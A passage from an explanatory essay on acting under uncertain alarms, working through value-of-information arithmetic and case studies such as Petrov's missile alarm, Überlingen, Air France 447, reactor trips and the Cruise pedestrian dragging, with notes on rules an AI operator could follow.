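Checking the gauge also has a drawback, even if it is only the time it takes. Suppose ignoring a true alarm does as much harm as 50 needless shutdowns. If the operator shuts down at every alarm, it does so needlessly 999 times in 1,098, an average of 0.91 needless shutdowns per alarm. Ignoring every alarm would do as much harm, on average, as 4.5 needless shutdowns per alarm.

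If it checks the gauge first and shuts down only when the pressure is low, it shuts down needlessly about 50 times and misses 9.9 leaks. Counting each missed leak as 50 needless shutdowns, the total is 50 + 9.9 × 50 = 545, or 0.50 per alarm. The check saves the equivalent of about 0.4 of a needless shutdown per alarm.

This assumes that the check takes no time. Let d be the chance that a real leak catches fire while the operator is checking. The gauge would have given a false reading for 9.9 of the 99 real leaks anyway. For each of the other 89.1, the delay adds an average harm equivalent to 50 × d shutdowns. The check saves 454 shutdowns over the 1,098 alarms, so it stops being worthwhile when 89.1 × 50 × d reaches 454, or when d is about 0.10. If more than roughly one leak in ten would ignite during the delay, the operator should shut down without checking the gauge.

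At a miss cost of 200, the check isn't worth even a second, because the operator would shut down whether the gauge showed low or normal pressure. Decision theorists call the saving from a check the value of information, an idea that *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) traces to work by Lindley in 1956 and Howard in 1966. *Active Inference as Context Acquisition for AI Agents* (2026) proves the general rule that an AI agent should gather information exactly when the expected drop in loss is greater than the cost of getting it.

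Being very unsure is a reason to check only if the result could change what the operator does. *When AI Agents Should Repair, Replan, or Abandon* (2026) makes this point about an agent whose plan has been disrupted by an unknown amount. Diagnosing the disruption helps only if some possible answers call for keeping the plan and others for rebuilding it. If they all lead to the same action, the agent gains nothing from the diagnosis, however wide the range of possibilities.

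Doctors face the same choice when they decide whether to treat a patient, test first, or do neither. *The Threshold Approach to Clinical Decision Making* (Pauker and Kassirer, 1980) divides the probability that a patient has a disease into three zones. Below a lower threshold, the doctor should neither test nor treat. Above a higher threshold, the doctor should treat without testing. Between the two, the doctor should test and base treatment on the result.

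For the gas plant at a miss cost of 50, a free and instant look at the gauge can change the decision if the probability before the look is between about 0.1 and 16 percent. An alarm raises the probability to 9 percent, which is within this range. If each look cost a tenth of a shutdown, the range would shrink to between about 0.3 and 14 percent. At a miss cost of 200, even a free look is useful only up to about 4.5 percent, which the probability already exceeds after an alarm.

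A check is also useful only when the stakes fall in a middle range. After an alarm, the gauge can change the decision only if a miss is between about 0.6 and 96 times as bad as a shutdown. *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (2026) derives a similar range for agents that decide whether to rely on information they stored earlier. The agent should act without checking when a mistake would do little harm, and refrain when it would do great harm. The upper limit disappears if the check is perfectly reliable and the burden of making it is small enough. In the plant, a gauge that was never wrong would save the equivalent of 0.91 of a shutdown, however bad a miss was. When the stakes are high, operators therefore have reason to build better checks before an incident, even if they should often skip a mediocre one during it.

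Treating the gauge as only "normal" or "low" also discards information, because a pressure just below the normal range is weaker evidence than one near zero. Mungan argues in *The Undertesting Bias in Clinical Decision Making* that this simplification makes doctors test too little, because the best cutoff for a positive result depends on how probable the disease was before the test. An AI operator that receives the actual pressure can use a separate likelihood ratio for each value.

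Waiting is a kind of check, because more evidence arrives without the operator doing anything. Suppose 80 percent of false alarms stop within a minute, but only 1 percent of real ones do. If the alarm is still sounding after a minute, the probability of a leak rises from 9 to 33 percent. If it has stopped, the probability falls to about 0.1 percent. If missing a leak is as bad as 50 shutdowns, waiting a minute saves an average of about 0.7 of a shutdown compared with shutting down immediately, which is more than looking at the gauge saves. Waiting becomes worse than shutting down immediately if more than about 15 percent of leaks would ignite within that minute.

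In *Optimality of delayed reward attainment under uncertainty*, Wang, Vladimirsky and Bizyaeva (2026) studied a related problem, in which a robot or an animal moves toward one of two rewards while it is still learning what one of them is worth. Delay was often the best policy, especially when the options were hard to tell apart at first and waiting did little harm. But many incidents get worse during a delay, as at Three Mile Island, where the reactor lost more water every minute the valve stayed open.

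### When the alarm and the gauge share a fault

The calculations so far assume that the gauge's errors are independent of the gas alarm's. Suppose instead that half of all false gas alarms come from a dip in a shared power supply, which also makes the gauge read low. A low reading then occurs in 52.5 percent of false alarms instead of 5 percent, and its likelihood ratio drops from 18 to 1.7. The probability of a leak, given an alarm and a low reading, falls from 64 percent to 14.5 percent.

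The shared fault also makes a normal reading weaker evidence, though the effect is smaller. When the alarm sounds and pressure reads normal, the fault raises the probability that the alarm is real from 1.03 to 2.04 percent. If a miss is 50 times as bad as an unnecessary shutdown, that is just above the 1.96 percent threshold for shutting down. The operator should then shut down whatever the gauge shows, so checking it first has no value. If the shared fault caused only a tenth of the false alarms, checking would still reduce the expected harm by about 0.3 times that of an unnecessary shutdown.

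The leak itself could also disable the gauge. For example, the escaping gas might chill the gauge's connecting tube until it ices over, leaving the gauge stuck at its last normal value in 30 percent of leaks. A normal reading would then occur in 37 percent of real leaks, and the probability of a leak after an alarm and a normal reading would be 3.7 percent, which is enough to justify a shutdown. At Three Mile Island, too, the leak made the water gauge misleading.

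If there is a small chance of a hidden shared fault, more agreeing evidence can lower the probability that a conclusion is correct. *Too good to be true* (Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a Roman pot that is equally likely to have come from Britain or Italy. A test for a trace element is positive for 70 percent of British pots and 30 percent of Italian ones. But 1 percent of all pots come from makers who added the element to their clay, and these test positive 90 percent of the time, wherever they were made.

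Five positive tests in a row raise the probability that the pot is British to about 95 percent, but further positives lower it. An ordinary British pot would pass 20 tests in a row less than once in a thousand times, while a pot with added element would do so about 12 percent of the time. Twenty positives therefore point to added element, which is not evidence of where the pot came from, and the probability that it is British drops to about 62 percent. Gunn and colleagues did the same calculation for witnesses who pick a suspect out of a police line-up. If just 1 in 10,000 line-ups is biased toward the suspect, ten witnesses who all agree are weaker evidence of guilt than three.

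AI agents that read the same source can produce this false agreement too. *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (2026) describes several agents that shared one information feed. They still accepted rumors more than half the time, whether they decided by majority vote or a judge with access to the original material reviewed the question. An operator that gives four copies of a model the same readings and asks whether the gas alarm is real should count their agreement as little more than one opinion.

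### Actions that can't be undone, and plants with no safe state

A needless shutdown of the gas plant is a nuisance, but the plant can restart. Suppose instead that the only way to stop a leak is to flood the equipment with a chemical that ruins it, which does as much harm as 20 ordinary shutdowns. If missing a leak still does as much harm as 50, the action threshold rises to 20/70, or 29 percent. The alarm alone no longer justifies acting, but the alarm together with a low pressure reading does.

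The check also becomes much more valuable. Without it, the operator's best choice after an alarm is to carry on, with an average loss equivalent to 4.5 shutdowns. Checking the gauge first reduces this to 1.4. Delay also matters less, because the alternative to checking is now to carry on. Checking remains the better choice until nearly 80 percent of leaks would ignite before the check was finished.

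When an action is easy to undo, the operator can act before it checks. Suppose it can close the gas valves for a few minutes at a tenth of the cost of a full shutdown, look at the gauge, and reopen them if the pressure was normal when they closed. At a miss cost of 50, this costs about 0.58 of a shutdown per alarm. Checking with the valves open costs 0.50, plus any harm during the delay. The brief stop is better if more than about 2 percent of leaks would ignite during the delay.

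Some equipment, such as a plane in flight, has no safe state to switch to. In the gas plant, suppose the gas also powers the pumps that cool another unit, so the harm from a needless shutdown is 5 instead of 1. Suppose also that a shutdown prevents the harm from a real leak only half the time, so the benefit of shutting down for a real leak is 25 instead of 50. Shutting down is then justified only if the probability of a leak is above 5 / (5 + 25), or 17 percent, and the alarm alone again doesn't raise it that high.

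A single threshold is also not enough when the possible causes call for opposite actions, as with the water tank whose level gauge didn't move. Suppose the operator thinks there is a 50 percent chance that the gauge is stuck, a 30 percent chance that a flow meter is wrong, and a 20 percent chance that the tank is leaking. Stopping the inflow loses 30 units if there is a leak and 1 unit if a flow meter is wrong. Keeping the water flowing loses 10 units if the gauge is stuck.

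The average loss is 0.2 × 30 + 0.3 × 1 = 6.3 from stopping the inflow and 0.5 × 10 = 5 from keeping it open. The operator should therefore keep the water flowing, even though the most likely explanation, a stuck gauge, would call for stopping it. An operator that acts only on the most probable diagnosis will get cases like this wrong.

### Stanislav Petrov's missile alarm

Shortly after midnight on September 26, 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was commanding a bunker south of Moscow that received data from Soviet early-warning satellites. A siren went off and a screen showed the word "launch". The computers reported a missile leaving the United States, and soon four more. In the BBC's *Stanislav Petrov*, he recalls that the system rated the alert's reliability as "highest". He called the duty officer at army headquarters and reported a malfunction. Twenty-three minutes later nothing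 had landed, and he knew the alarm had been false.

Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000), in *False alarm, nuclear danger*, offer a likely cause, which they call a guess. The satellite, the sun and a missile base in Montana were almost exactly in line that night. High clouds above the base probably reflected sunlight into the satellite's infrared sensors, which detected rockets by their hot gases.

Some of the things Petrov knew when he made his decision were much better evidence than others. The alarm was evidence of an attack, but nobody could say how strong. The Soviet Union had only recently put the satellites into service, and Petrov believed it had rushed them. With so little experience of the system, he had no reliable false-alarm rate for judging how much weight to give the alarm.

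His crew then checked the equipment. The Register (2013) quotes him as saying in 2004 that they went through 30 levels of checks and that the reports kept coming back "All is correct." This ruled out some equipment faults. But the sensors were receiving a real, bright infrared signal, so checks of the electronics would give the same result for a missile and for sunlight on a cloud. Thirty passed checks therefore did little to tell the two apart (a likelihood ratio close to 1). Petrov told the BBC that the clean result made him suspicious, because he wasn't sure that a real target could pass every level. The line-up calculation by Gunn and colleagues shows that such a suspicion can be reasonable.

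The four additional launch warnings didn't add much evidence either. They would normally be strong confirmation, but the same sunlight on other clouds caused them all.

His best evidence for a false alarm was that the system reported only five missiles. His training had taught him that an American attack would involve a huge number, and Forden quotes him in *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* as saying that "when people start a war, they don't start it with only five missiles." Five launches would be very unlikely in a real attack but unremarkable in a false alarm. The strength of this evidence depended on his assumption about American plans, and it grew as minutes passed and no more launches appeared.

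Petrov also had no confirmation from radar. Physics Today lists this among his reasons, but adds that the ground radars would have picked up real missiles only minutes later. According to Forden and colleagues, the radars could give at most about 15 minutes' warning, compared with perhaps 30 from the satellites. The radars would therefore have shown nothing for roughly the first 15 minutes of a real attack, so the lack of a radar signal was almost no evidence of a false alarm at the start. It would have become very strong evidence later, but waiting for it would have used up half of the warning time. The BBC also reports that a separate group of operators told him they had registered no missiles. It is unclear from the accounts whether those operators would have seen real missiles so early, and the value of their report depends on that.

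Petrov later put the odds at 50-50. If he meant this literally, it is hard to reconcile with his reasoning. Suppose that seeing only five missiles was 20 times more likely in a false alarm than in an attack. To end at even odds, he would have had to start at 20 to 1 in favor of an attack, a probability of about 95 percent. More likely, he was expressing how unsure he felt.

Sources disagree about how much Petrov's decision could have changed. The BBC describes Soviet retaliation as almost certain if he had passed the alarm on. Pavel Podvig, who studies Russian nuclear forces, disagrees. In *The Man Who Helped Avert Nuclear Armageddon* (Korducki, 2025), he says that alerts went up the chain of command automatically, and that the leadership would have launched only after nuclear explosions on Soviet soil. "Nobody would've pressed the button," he said. Forden is less sure, and thinks the Soviet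 Union might have launched by mistake if the sunlight had produced hundreds of false missiles instead of five. Podvig's account is more specific about procedure. If he is right, reporting a false alarm or dismissing a real one would have done far less harm than the popular story suggests, because other people and instruments still stood between Petrov's report and a launch.

The outcome doesn't show that Petrov's policy was good. The alarm was false, so an officer who dismissed every alarm without looking at anything would also have been right that night, as would one who flipped a coin and got lucky. Judging the policy requires asking how it would do over many alarms, including real ones. A rule of dismissing any attack of five missiles or fewer would do badly against a small or accidental launch.

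Other incidents add little to this record. Forden describes four nuclear false alarms between 1979 and 1995, none of which led to a launch. But even a policy that fails half the time would handle four alarms without failing about once in 16 tries. Russia Matters' *In the Thick of It* repeats a remark by General George Butler, who took over the US Strategic Air Command in 1991. He credited the escape from nuclear war to skill, luck and divine intervention, and suspected that divine intervention had contributed the most.

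The way officers resolved the alarms is more informative than the outcomes. In November 1979, someone put a training tape into the computer that ran the American warning programs, and screens at three command posts showed a massive Soviet attack. Within minutes, officers checked the raw satellite data and contacted the radar stations, and neither showed any missiles. In June 1980, a faulty computer chip made the displays jump from two missiles to none to 200, and different command posts saw different numbers. Officers again checked the raw data. This check would work against many kinds of computer fault, because the satellites and radars didn't depend on the computers that had gone wrong. Petrov had no such check in his first minutes. The Soviet Union apparently added one the next year by placing a satellite to watch the American missile fields from a different angle.

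### When nobody knows the probabilities

One objection to this arithmetic is that the numbers are guesses. If a plant has never had a serious leak, nobody can say whether the chance of one is 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 100,000. The problem is extreme for nuclear warnings. In *What happens if AI goes nuclear?*, Messmer (2025) notes that nuclear crises have produced little data and that each one depends on the history and strategic culture of the countries involved. She argues that an AI system trained on other crises would be more likely to miss or misread the signals.

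The objection is right that these numbers are guesses, but an operator that refuses to estimate them still makes assumptions about them when it acts. If a missed leak does as much harm as 50 shutdowns, an operator that ignores an alarm is acting as if the probability of a leak were below 2 percent, whether or not it has calculated one. The operator can estimate that probability without treating the estimate as a measurement.

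One way is a sensitivity analysis, which works out how wrong each number would have to be to change the decision. The table shows this analysis for an operator that has heard the alarm, seen normal pressure and decided to carry on, with the loss from a miss set at 50.

| Quantity | Assumed value | The operator should shut down instead if it is |
|---|---|---|
| Shifts with a leak | 0.1% | above 0.19% |
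| Leaks that set off the alarm | 99% | (no possible value changes the decision) |
| Leak-free shifts with a false alarm | 1% | below 0.52% |
| Real leaks with normal pressure | 10% | above 19% |
| False alarms with normal pressure | 95% | below 50% |
| Cost of a miss, in shutdowns | 50 | above 96 |

Better data on the rate of leaks would help the operator, since the rate only has to double to change the decision. Measuring the alarm's detection rate more exactly would be a waste of time. The operator also needs better data on the share of real leaks that the gauge misses, which a modest amount of testing leaves uncertain. If engineers simulate 20 leaks and the gauge catches them all, its true miss rate could still be as high as 14 percent at 95 percent confidence.

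The table changes one number at a time, which can make a decision look safer than it is. If the leak rate were 0.15 percent and the gauge missed 14 percent of leaks, neither error alone would change the decision, but together they would raise the probability to 2.1 percent, enough to require a shutdown.

Another approach is to give each uncertain number a range and check whether the decision is the same throughout. Suppose the false-alarm rate could be anywhere from 0.1 to 5 percent. After an alarm with normal pressure, the probability of a leak is then between 0.2 and 9.5 percent. If a missed leak is 5 times as bad as an unnecessary shutdown, the threshold for shutting down is 17 percent, and the operator can carry on without a better estimate of the rate. If it is 1,000 times as bad, the threshold is 0.1 percent, and the operator should shut down. If it is 50 times as bad, the threshold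 is about 2 percent, which is inside the range, so the decision depends on the actual false-alarm rate.

For such cases some decision theorists recommend a worst-case rule, which picks the action whose worst result is least bad. In its simplest form this rule ignores the evidence. If a needless shutdown is a loss of 1 and a missed leak is a loss of 50, the operator would shut down at every alarm, however weak the evidence of a leak. A milder version keeps the evidence and uses the worst probability in the range. At 9.5 percent, the average loss from carrying on would be 4.7, and the loss from shutting down can never exceed 1, so the operator shuts down. This is sensible when the operator can reach a safe state with little loss. It would have been little help to a Soviet leader deciding whether to launch, because the worst result of either choice was a nuclear war.

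An operator willing to assign probabilities to the values in the range can average over them instead. For a single alarm, only the average matters, so a false-alarm rate that is equally likely to be 0.1 or 1.9 percent gives the same 9 percent chance of a leak as a rate known to be 1 percent. With repeated alarms, the uncertainty about the rate also matters, because a second alarm in the same shift may mean either that there is a leak or that this detector has the higher false-alarm rate.

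None of these methods covers a cause that nobody has thought of. Petrov's superiors could have put generous ranges on every known fault in the satellites and still left out sunlight on clouds. An operator can at most set aside some probability for an unlisted fault that would produce the same readings whether or not the danger is real. Even a small probability limits how sure the operator can become. In the line-up example of Gunn and colleagues, a 1 percent chance of a biased procedure kept the probability of guilt below 95 percent, however many witnesses agreed.

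## Rules fixed before the incident

Weighing evidence takes time and some idea of the false-alarm rate. The crews of two airliners on a collision course may have only half a minute and not know the rate. In aviation and nuclear power, engineers and regulators therefore make many of these decisions years in advance. They decide which reading should take priority, write that down as a rule, and train operators to follow it without reconsidering it.

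Rules are fixed before an incident partly because operators lack time during one, but also because people under stress tend to hold on to their first explanation and fit later evidence to it, as the crew at Three Mile Island did for two hours. The people who write a rule can study recordings of many past incidents, including ones in which a crew's judgment was wrong. When two operators have to act at the same moment, with a rule each knows what the other will do.

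A rule fixed before an incident sets a threshold for action across a whole class of incidents. Suppose that obeying a false collision alert does 1 unit of harm and a collision does 1 million. A pilot should then obey any alert that has more than about a one-in-a-million chance of being real. Even if 999 alerts in 1,000 were false, the pilot should obey each one without debating it. The drawback is that the rule ignores anything else the operator knows at the time, which would sometimes have led to a better decision.

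### Collision alerts and Überlingen

Airliners carry TCAS (Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System), which regulators also call ACAS. It sends radio queries to nearby aircraft about once a second, gets their altitude, and calculates their distance from the time the reply takes. If another plane comes too close, TCAS first gives a traffic warning. If the two keep converging, it gives a resolution advisory, a spoken command such as "climb" or "descend". When both planes have TCAS, the two computers coordinate so that one crew hears "climb" and the other "descend".

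On the night of July 1, 2002, a Russian Tupolev with 69 people on board and a Boeing 757 cargo plane with two pilots were both at 36,000 feet near Überlingen in southern Germany. Their courses crossed at right angles, and a single air traffic controller in Zurich was responsible for both planes. The BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004) gives the sequence of events to the second.

| Seconds before the collision | In the Tupolev | In the Boeing |
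|---|---|---|
| 50 | Traffic warning | Traffic warning |
| 43 | The controller tells the crew to descend quickly, and they start down | |
| 36 | TCAS commands "climb"; the crew keep descending | TCAS commands "descend"; the captain starts down |
| 29 | The controller repeats his instruction | |
| 22 | | TCAS commands a faster descent, and the captain complies |
| 13 | | The crew report their descent by radio, but the controller doesn't hear it |
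| 8 | TCAS commands a faster climb; the plane is still descending | |

All 71 people died. The planes would have stayed apart if both crews had followed the controller or both had followed TCAS. The BFU found that the controller's instruction, though late, would have prevented the collision if TCAS had not also told the Boeing to descend. If both crews had followed TCAS, one climbing and the other descending, each at 1,500 feet a minute, the vertical gap would have grown by 50 feet every second.

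The Tupolev's crew had plenty of information about the other plane. They had discussed it for more than a minute and a half, they could see it, and their display showed it at their own height. When TCAS commanded a climb, a co-pilot said so, and the instructor in command answered that the controller was guiding them down. The controller then repeated his instruction, which sounded like confirmation but was based on the same radar picture.

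The controller's radar picture refreshed only every 12 seconds and did not show the Boeing's descent until 8 seconds before the collision, when he was busy with a third plane. He also told the crew that the other plane was on their right when it was on their left. According to a safety notice reported by FlightGlobal, pilots should trust TCAS first because a controller's radar updates more slowly and less accurately, especially when a plane is climbing or descending fast.

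The crew also needed to know that a "climb" command for them normally meant a "descend" command for the Boeing. The BFU thought the instructor may not have known this. None of the crew had practiced TCAS responses in a simulator, and their manual was inconsistent. One passage made air traffic control the basic protection against collisions, while another prohibited maneuvering against a TCAS command. International guidance also left the choice to the pilot's judgment. The BFU disagreed, because the pilot "has no better basis for his decision than TCAS can give".

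The UK CAA's *SERA.11014 ACAS resolution advisory (RA)*, the British text of a rule that European regulators also use, now requires pilots to follow a resolution advisory immediately, even against a controller's instruction, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. Pilots must never maneuver in the direction opposite to the advisory, and the controller must not try to change the plane's path until the pilot reports "clear of conflict".

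ICAO, the United Nations aviation agency, specifies part of this exception in its guidance, which gives stall, ground and windshear (a sudden change in the wind) warnings precedence over TCAS. Seeing the other plane is not an exception, since a pilot may be looking at the wrong one, particularly at night. EASA, the European Union's regulator, has cautioned that some crews may read their manuals as permission to disregard a command because of what they see.

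TCAS gives no commands below 900 feet for a descending plane or 1,100 feet for a climbing one, according to the NTSB (2026), the US agency that investigates transport accidents. On January 29, 2025, an Army helicopter and an American Airlines jet collided near Washington's Reagan National airport, killing 67 people. TCAS worked as designed, giving the jet's crew a traffic warning about 20 seconds before the collision but no command, because they were too low. The NTSB has since asked the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to study whether a newer version could give commands at lower heights.

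About a month after that accident, crews near the same airport got commands to avoid planes that did not exist. In a letter to two cabinet secretaries, members of the U.S. House of Representatives (2025) counted ten false resolution advisories and three abandoned landings. They wrote that the FAA had traced the alerts to counter-drone equipment run by the Secret Service. FlightGlobal reported that the FAA's acting head confirmed to a senator that the equipment had interfered with the radio band TCAS uses. The Secret Service denied involvement, according to FLYING's *Secret Service Denies Involvement in False TCAS Alerts*.

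Crews who obeyed these commands were still right to do so. An abandoned landing takes a few extra minutes, and no crew could be sure that its alert was false. But the interference had raised the false-alarm rate for every plane in the area, and only someone who saw all the reports together could recognize the pattern. A fixed rule therefore needs people outside the cockpit who keep checking how often it is wrong.

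### Ground-proximity warnings

A ground-proximity warning alerts a crew that they are about to fly into terrain. Early versions used radio to measure the plane's height above the ground and how quickly that height was shrinking. The US government made airlines install them after a TWA jet hit a ridge in Virginia in December 1974, killing all 92 people on board. The early devices could not detect a steep slope ahead, so newer ones also compare the plane's position with a stored map.

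When the computer predicts an impact within about half a minute, a voice calls "Pull up". The crew must disconnect the autopilot, apply full power, level the wings, raise the nose, and climb until the warning has stopped and the plane is safely above the terrain. Manufacturers' procedures usually let a crew disregard the warning only in daylight and clear weather, when they can see the terrain and any obstacles and are certain there is no danger. At night or in cloud, they must pull up before looking for an explanation.

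A captain broke this rule on a demonstration flight of a Sukhoi Superjet in Indonesia on May 9, 2012. The plane was in cloud near Mount Salak when the terrain warning sounded, 38 seconds before impact. He assumed the system's stored map was wrong and switched the system off. All 45 people on board died. Simulator tests showed that the plane could have cleared the mountain if he had started climbing within 24 seconds of the first warning. His guess about the map was plausible, but he could not check it in cloud. If he had been right, climbing would have wasted only a little fuel.

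### Unreliable airspeed and Air France 447

Pilots sometimes need a rule for when to stop using a reading. A plane measures its airspeed with pitot tubes, which face forward and sense the pressure of the oncoming air. If ice or insects block them, the displayed speed can be far too high or too low. Pilots should suspect this when the speed displays disagree with one another, or when they don't fit the plane's height, nose angle and engine power.

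The crew then disconnects the autopilot and automatic throttle, which may be acting on the bad speed, and sets a known nose angle and power from memory. On an Airbus A330 above 10,000 feet, these are 5° nose-up and climb power. Once the plane is steady, the crew looks up the settings for level flight in a table. A crew that is already flying level and steady can go straight to the table. If a stall warning sounds, it takes priority, and the pilot must lower the nose.

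At a known weight and altitude, a given nose angle and engine power produce a predictable speed. Gyroscopes measure the angle and engine sensors measure the power, so a blocked pitot tube affects neither measurement. The rule replaces the suspect airspeed reading with a prediction from independent readings, much as a residual check does.

On June 1, 2009, ice crystals blocked the pitot tubes of Air France flight 447, an A330, as it cruised over the Atlantic at 35,000 feet. The autopilot disconnected, and the co-pilot at the controls raised the nose to more than 10°. The speed readings recovered within about a minute, but by then the plane had climbed to nearly 38,000 feet, lost speed and stalled. It hit the ocean less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected, killing all 228 people on board.

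French investigators found that the crew never called for the unreliable-airspeed procedure. The co-pilots had practiced it at low altitude but not in cruise. If they had kept the same nose angle and power, the plane would have kept flying normally. The accident is therefore poor evidence against the rule, but it shows how little a rule helps when the crew doesn't recognize that it applies.

The stall warning also became misleading. It sounded continuously for 54 seconds, then stopped when the measured speed fell below 60 knots, because the computers treated the angle-of-attack data as invalid below that speed. When the pilot later lowered the nose, which was the correct response, the speed rose enough for the warning to start again. A crew relying on the warning alone could have concluded that lowering the nose was causing the stall.

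### Reactor procedures based on symptoms

Before 1979, American reactor crews had a separate emergency procedure for each kind of accident. They had to work out what had happened, such as a broken pipe or a broken steam line, before they could choose a procedure. If they got the diagnosis wrong, as at Three Mile Island, they could follow the wrong procedure.

The procedures that followed start from symptoms. At plants with Westinghouse reactors, the crew begins them when the reactor shuts down automatically or emergency cooling starts. Someone then keeps checking six vital functions in a fixed order of importance:

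1. stopping the chain reaction
2. cooling the core
3. removing heat through the steam generators
4. protecting the reactor vessel from cracking
5. keeping the containment building intact
6. keeping the right amount of water in the system

A few measurements determine each function's color, from green to red. For example, core cooling turns red if the temperature at the top of the core exceeds 1,200°F. The crew must then drop less important work and follow the steps for restoring core cooling, whatever the cause. Restoring a red function takes priority over finding the cause, but the crew still looks for it because a broken steam generator tube and a broken pipe need different repairs and later steps.

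The procedures also let the crew stop the emergency water only when the coolant is well below its boiling point, its pressure is steady or rising, the pressurizer contains enough water, and the steam generators can remove heat. A high pressurizer level, the reading that misled the crew at Three Mile Island, is no longer enough on its own.

US regulations add an exception for emergencies that nobody foresaw. A crew may depart from the plant's license conditions if it must act immediately to protect the public and no permitted action is clearly adequate. A licensed senior operator has to approve the departure first.

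A crew that follows symptoms still needs correct readings. The tsunami that hit the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan on March 11, 2011, cut the power to Unit 1's instruments. That evening workers got a water gauge running again, and it showed water above the top of the fuel. Later analysis indicated that the core had been uncovered for hours and was already melting. The gauge compared the water in the reactor with the water in a full reference pipe, and the heat had probably boiled much of the pipe's water away.

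### Automatic trips

A reactor's protective system acts without waiting for the crew. In one common design, four separate channels measure each important quantity, such as pressure. If any two of the four readings cross the limit, the system cuts the power that holds up the control rods, and the rods fall into the core. This is called a trip. A power failure also drops the rods, so one of the most likely equipment faults leads to a shutdown.

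Designers choose the number of votes to balance missed dangers against needless shutdowns. Suppose each channel independently has a 1 percent chance of missing a danger and a 1 percent chance of giving a false signal. Requiring two votes out of three cuts the chance of either error to about 3 in 10,000. With two votes out of four, the chance of a needless shutdown doubles to about 6 in 10,000, but the chance of missing a danger falls to about 4 in a million. The fourth channel also lets technicians test one channel while the other three keep working. Common-cause failures would make all these figures worse.

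Operators may always trip the reactor early by hand, and once a trip starts, it runs to completion. They may not block a trip, even if they doubt the readings behind it. The exceptions are bypasses that designers have approved in advance, for example to turn off a limit that applies only at very low power, or to take one channel out for testing.

The Chernobyl accident of April 26, 1986, is a standard example of the danger of blocking trips. To run a test, the operators had disabled several trips, including one that would have shut the reactor down as the test began. But the shutdown system was also dangerous. When the operators pressed the emergency button, graphite sections attached to the control rods displaced water at the bottom of the core and sped up the chain reaction there. A trip is safe only if the plant can reach the safe state from its present condition without passing through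 a more dangerous one.

### The Cruise collision

On October 2, 2023, a driverless car in San Francisco followed a fixed rule in a situation where doing so was dangerous. The car belonged to Cruise, a company owned mostly by General Motors. Cruise's cars made an emergency stop after some kinds of collision and pulled over to get out of traffic after others. Getting out of traffic was a sensible aim, and city officials had complained that year about stalled driverless cars blocking streets and fire engines.

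Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate and filed the resulting report with a California regulator (Cruise, 2024). According to the report, a human driver in a Nissan hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of the Cruise car, which also hit her. Fortune (2024) reports that the car stopped, but its software classed the crash as a side impact. The car then began to pull over with the woman pinned underneath and dragged her about 20 feet. She survived with severe injuries.

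Cruise also hired an engineering firm, Exponent, to find the technical cause. According to the IoT M2M Council's *Accident report slams Cruise leadership*, the car had correctly detected and tracked the pedestrian before the collision, but the wrong classification led it to pull over instead of making an emergency stop. Exponent also found that a side camera kept her legs in view until the car stopped. The software had evidence against its classification, but it was not required to account for the pedestrian before moving the car.

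A rough calculation shows why the car should have stayed where it was. Suppose that moving with a person underneath is 10,000 times as bad as blocking a lane for a few minutes. The car should then stay put if there is more than a 1 in 10,000 chance that someone is underneath. Just after the car has hit a pedestrian, the chance is much higher than that, whichever side of the car hit her.

The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended Cruise's driverless permit on October 24. The DMV wrote in its order, which Quinn Emanuel quotes, that the maneuver "increased the risk of, and may have caused, further injury to a pedestrian". In November Cruise recalled 950 cars to change their software so that they would stay put after a collision like this one. Cruise estimated in its recall report to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) that a similar crash with a risk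 of serious injury could happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles.

Cruise's driving record was too short to confirm this estimate. Its cars had driven roughly 5 million miles without a human driver and had one such crash, which gives a 95 percent confidence interval of about one crash per million miles to one per 200 million.

People can also measure an error rate only if they hear about the errors. Quinn Emanuel found that more than 100 Cruise employees knew about the dragging before the company met officials on October 3. In the meetings with the mayor's office, the DMV and NHTSA, Cruise staff planned to show the dragging in a 45-second video but didn't mention it aloud. Internet problems probably kept officials in three meetings from seeing the whole video clearly, so they had only partial readings too.

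The dragging is not in dispute, but these findings about Cruise's conduct deserve some caution. Quinn Emanuel worked for both Cruise and GM and did not interview the regulators, and Smith (2024) points out that the report does not cover GM's internal discussions.

### Which rules an AI operator can use

Like the other rules, the pull-over rule links a reading to a fixed action, but it is weaker than they are on four properties of a sound rule.

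| Rule | Measured error rate | Cheap, reversible action | True safe state | Defined exception |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow a collision command | Long experience, but radio interference can change the rate | Yes, a small change in height | Yes, once the planes are apart | Stall, windshear and ground warnings |
| Pull up at a ground warning | Long experience, but the stored map can be wrong | Yes, a climb and perhaps a second approach | Yes, height above the terrain | Daylight, with the terrain plainly in sight |
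| Set pitch and power | Known from flight tests if the crew has the right weight and height | Yes | No, the crew still has to land | A stall warning |
| Restore vital functions | Uncertain in severe accidents, which are rare | Mostly | Only while cooling continues | Immediate danger to the public, with a senior operator's approval |
| Trip the reactor | Regular tests of each channel | Lost power output | Only while cooling continues | Bypasses approved in advance |
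| Pull over after a collision | Too few miles to know | No, it can cause permanent injury | Only if nobody is underneath | An emergency stop for other kinds of collision |

Cruise had an exception, but the car used a single classification to choose between the emergency stop and the pull-over. One error both triggered the wrong action and kept the exception from applying. Better exceptions use separate evidence. For example, a stall warning depends on the airflow over the plane, while TCAS depends on radio replies from other aircraft.

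Automatic trips can stay the same when an AI operates the plant. Like a human crew, the AI should be able to shut the plant down early but not block a trip, whatever other protective functions engineers build around it.

The rule for collision-avoidance commands can also stay the same, and software may follow it better than people do. TCAS is designed for pilots who start to respond within five seconds, and some Airbus autopilots have flown the commands since 2009. An AI pilot should obey a command even if its own traffic data seems better, because the other crew's command depends on the AI obeying.

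After a ground warning, an AI pilot can carry out the same climb as a human pilot, but it can't use the exception for clear daylight, because that exception relies on human eyesight. Until developers have measured how often the AI's cameras miss terrain or misjudge its distance, the AI should pull up at every warning.

Software can hold a nose angle and power setting precisely when the airspeed is unreliable. Recognizing the problem is harder, as the crew of Air France flight 447 showed. Designers would have to define which specific disagreement between readings triggers the response, then keep the rejected airspeed out of every other calculation. The software should need more than agreement between the displays before it uses the airspeed again, because ice can block several pitot tubes at once.

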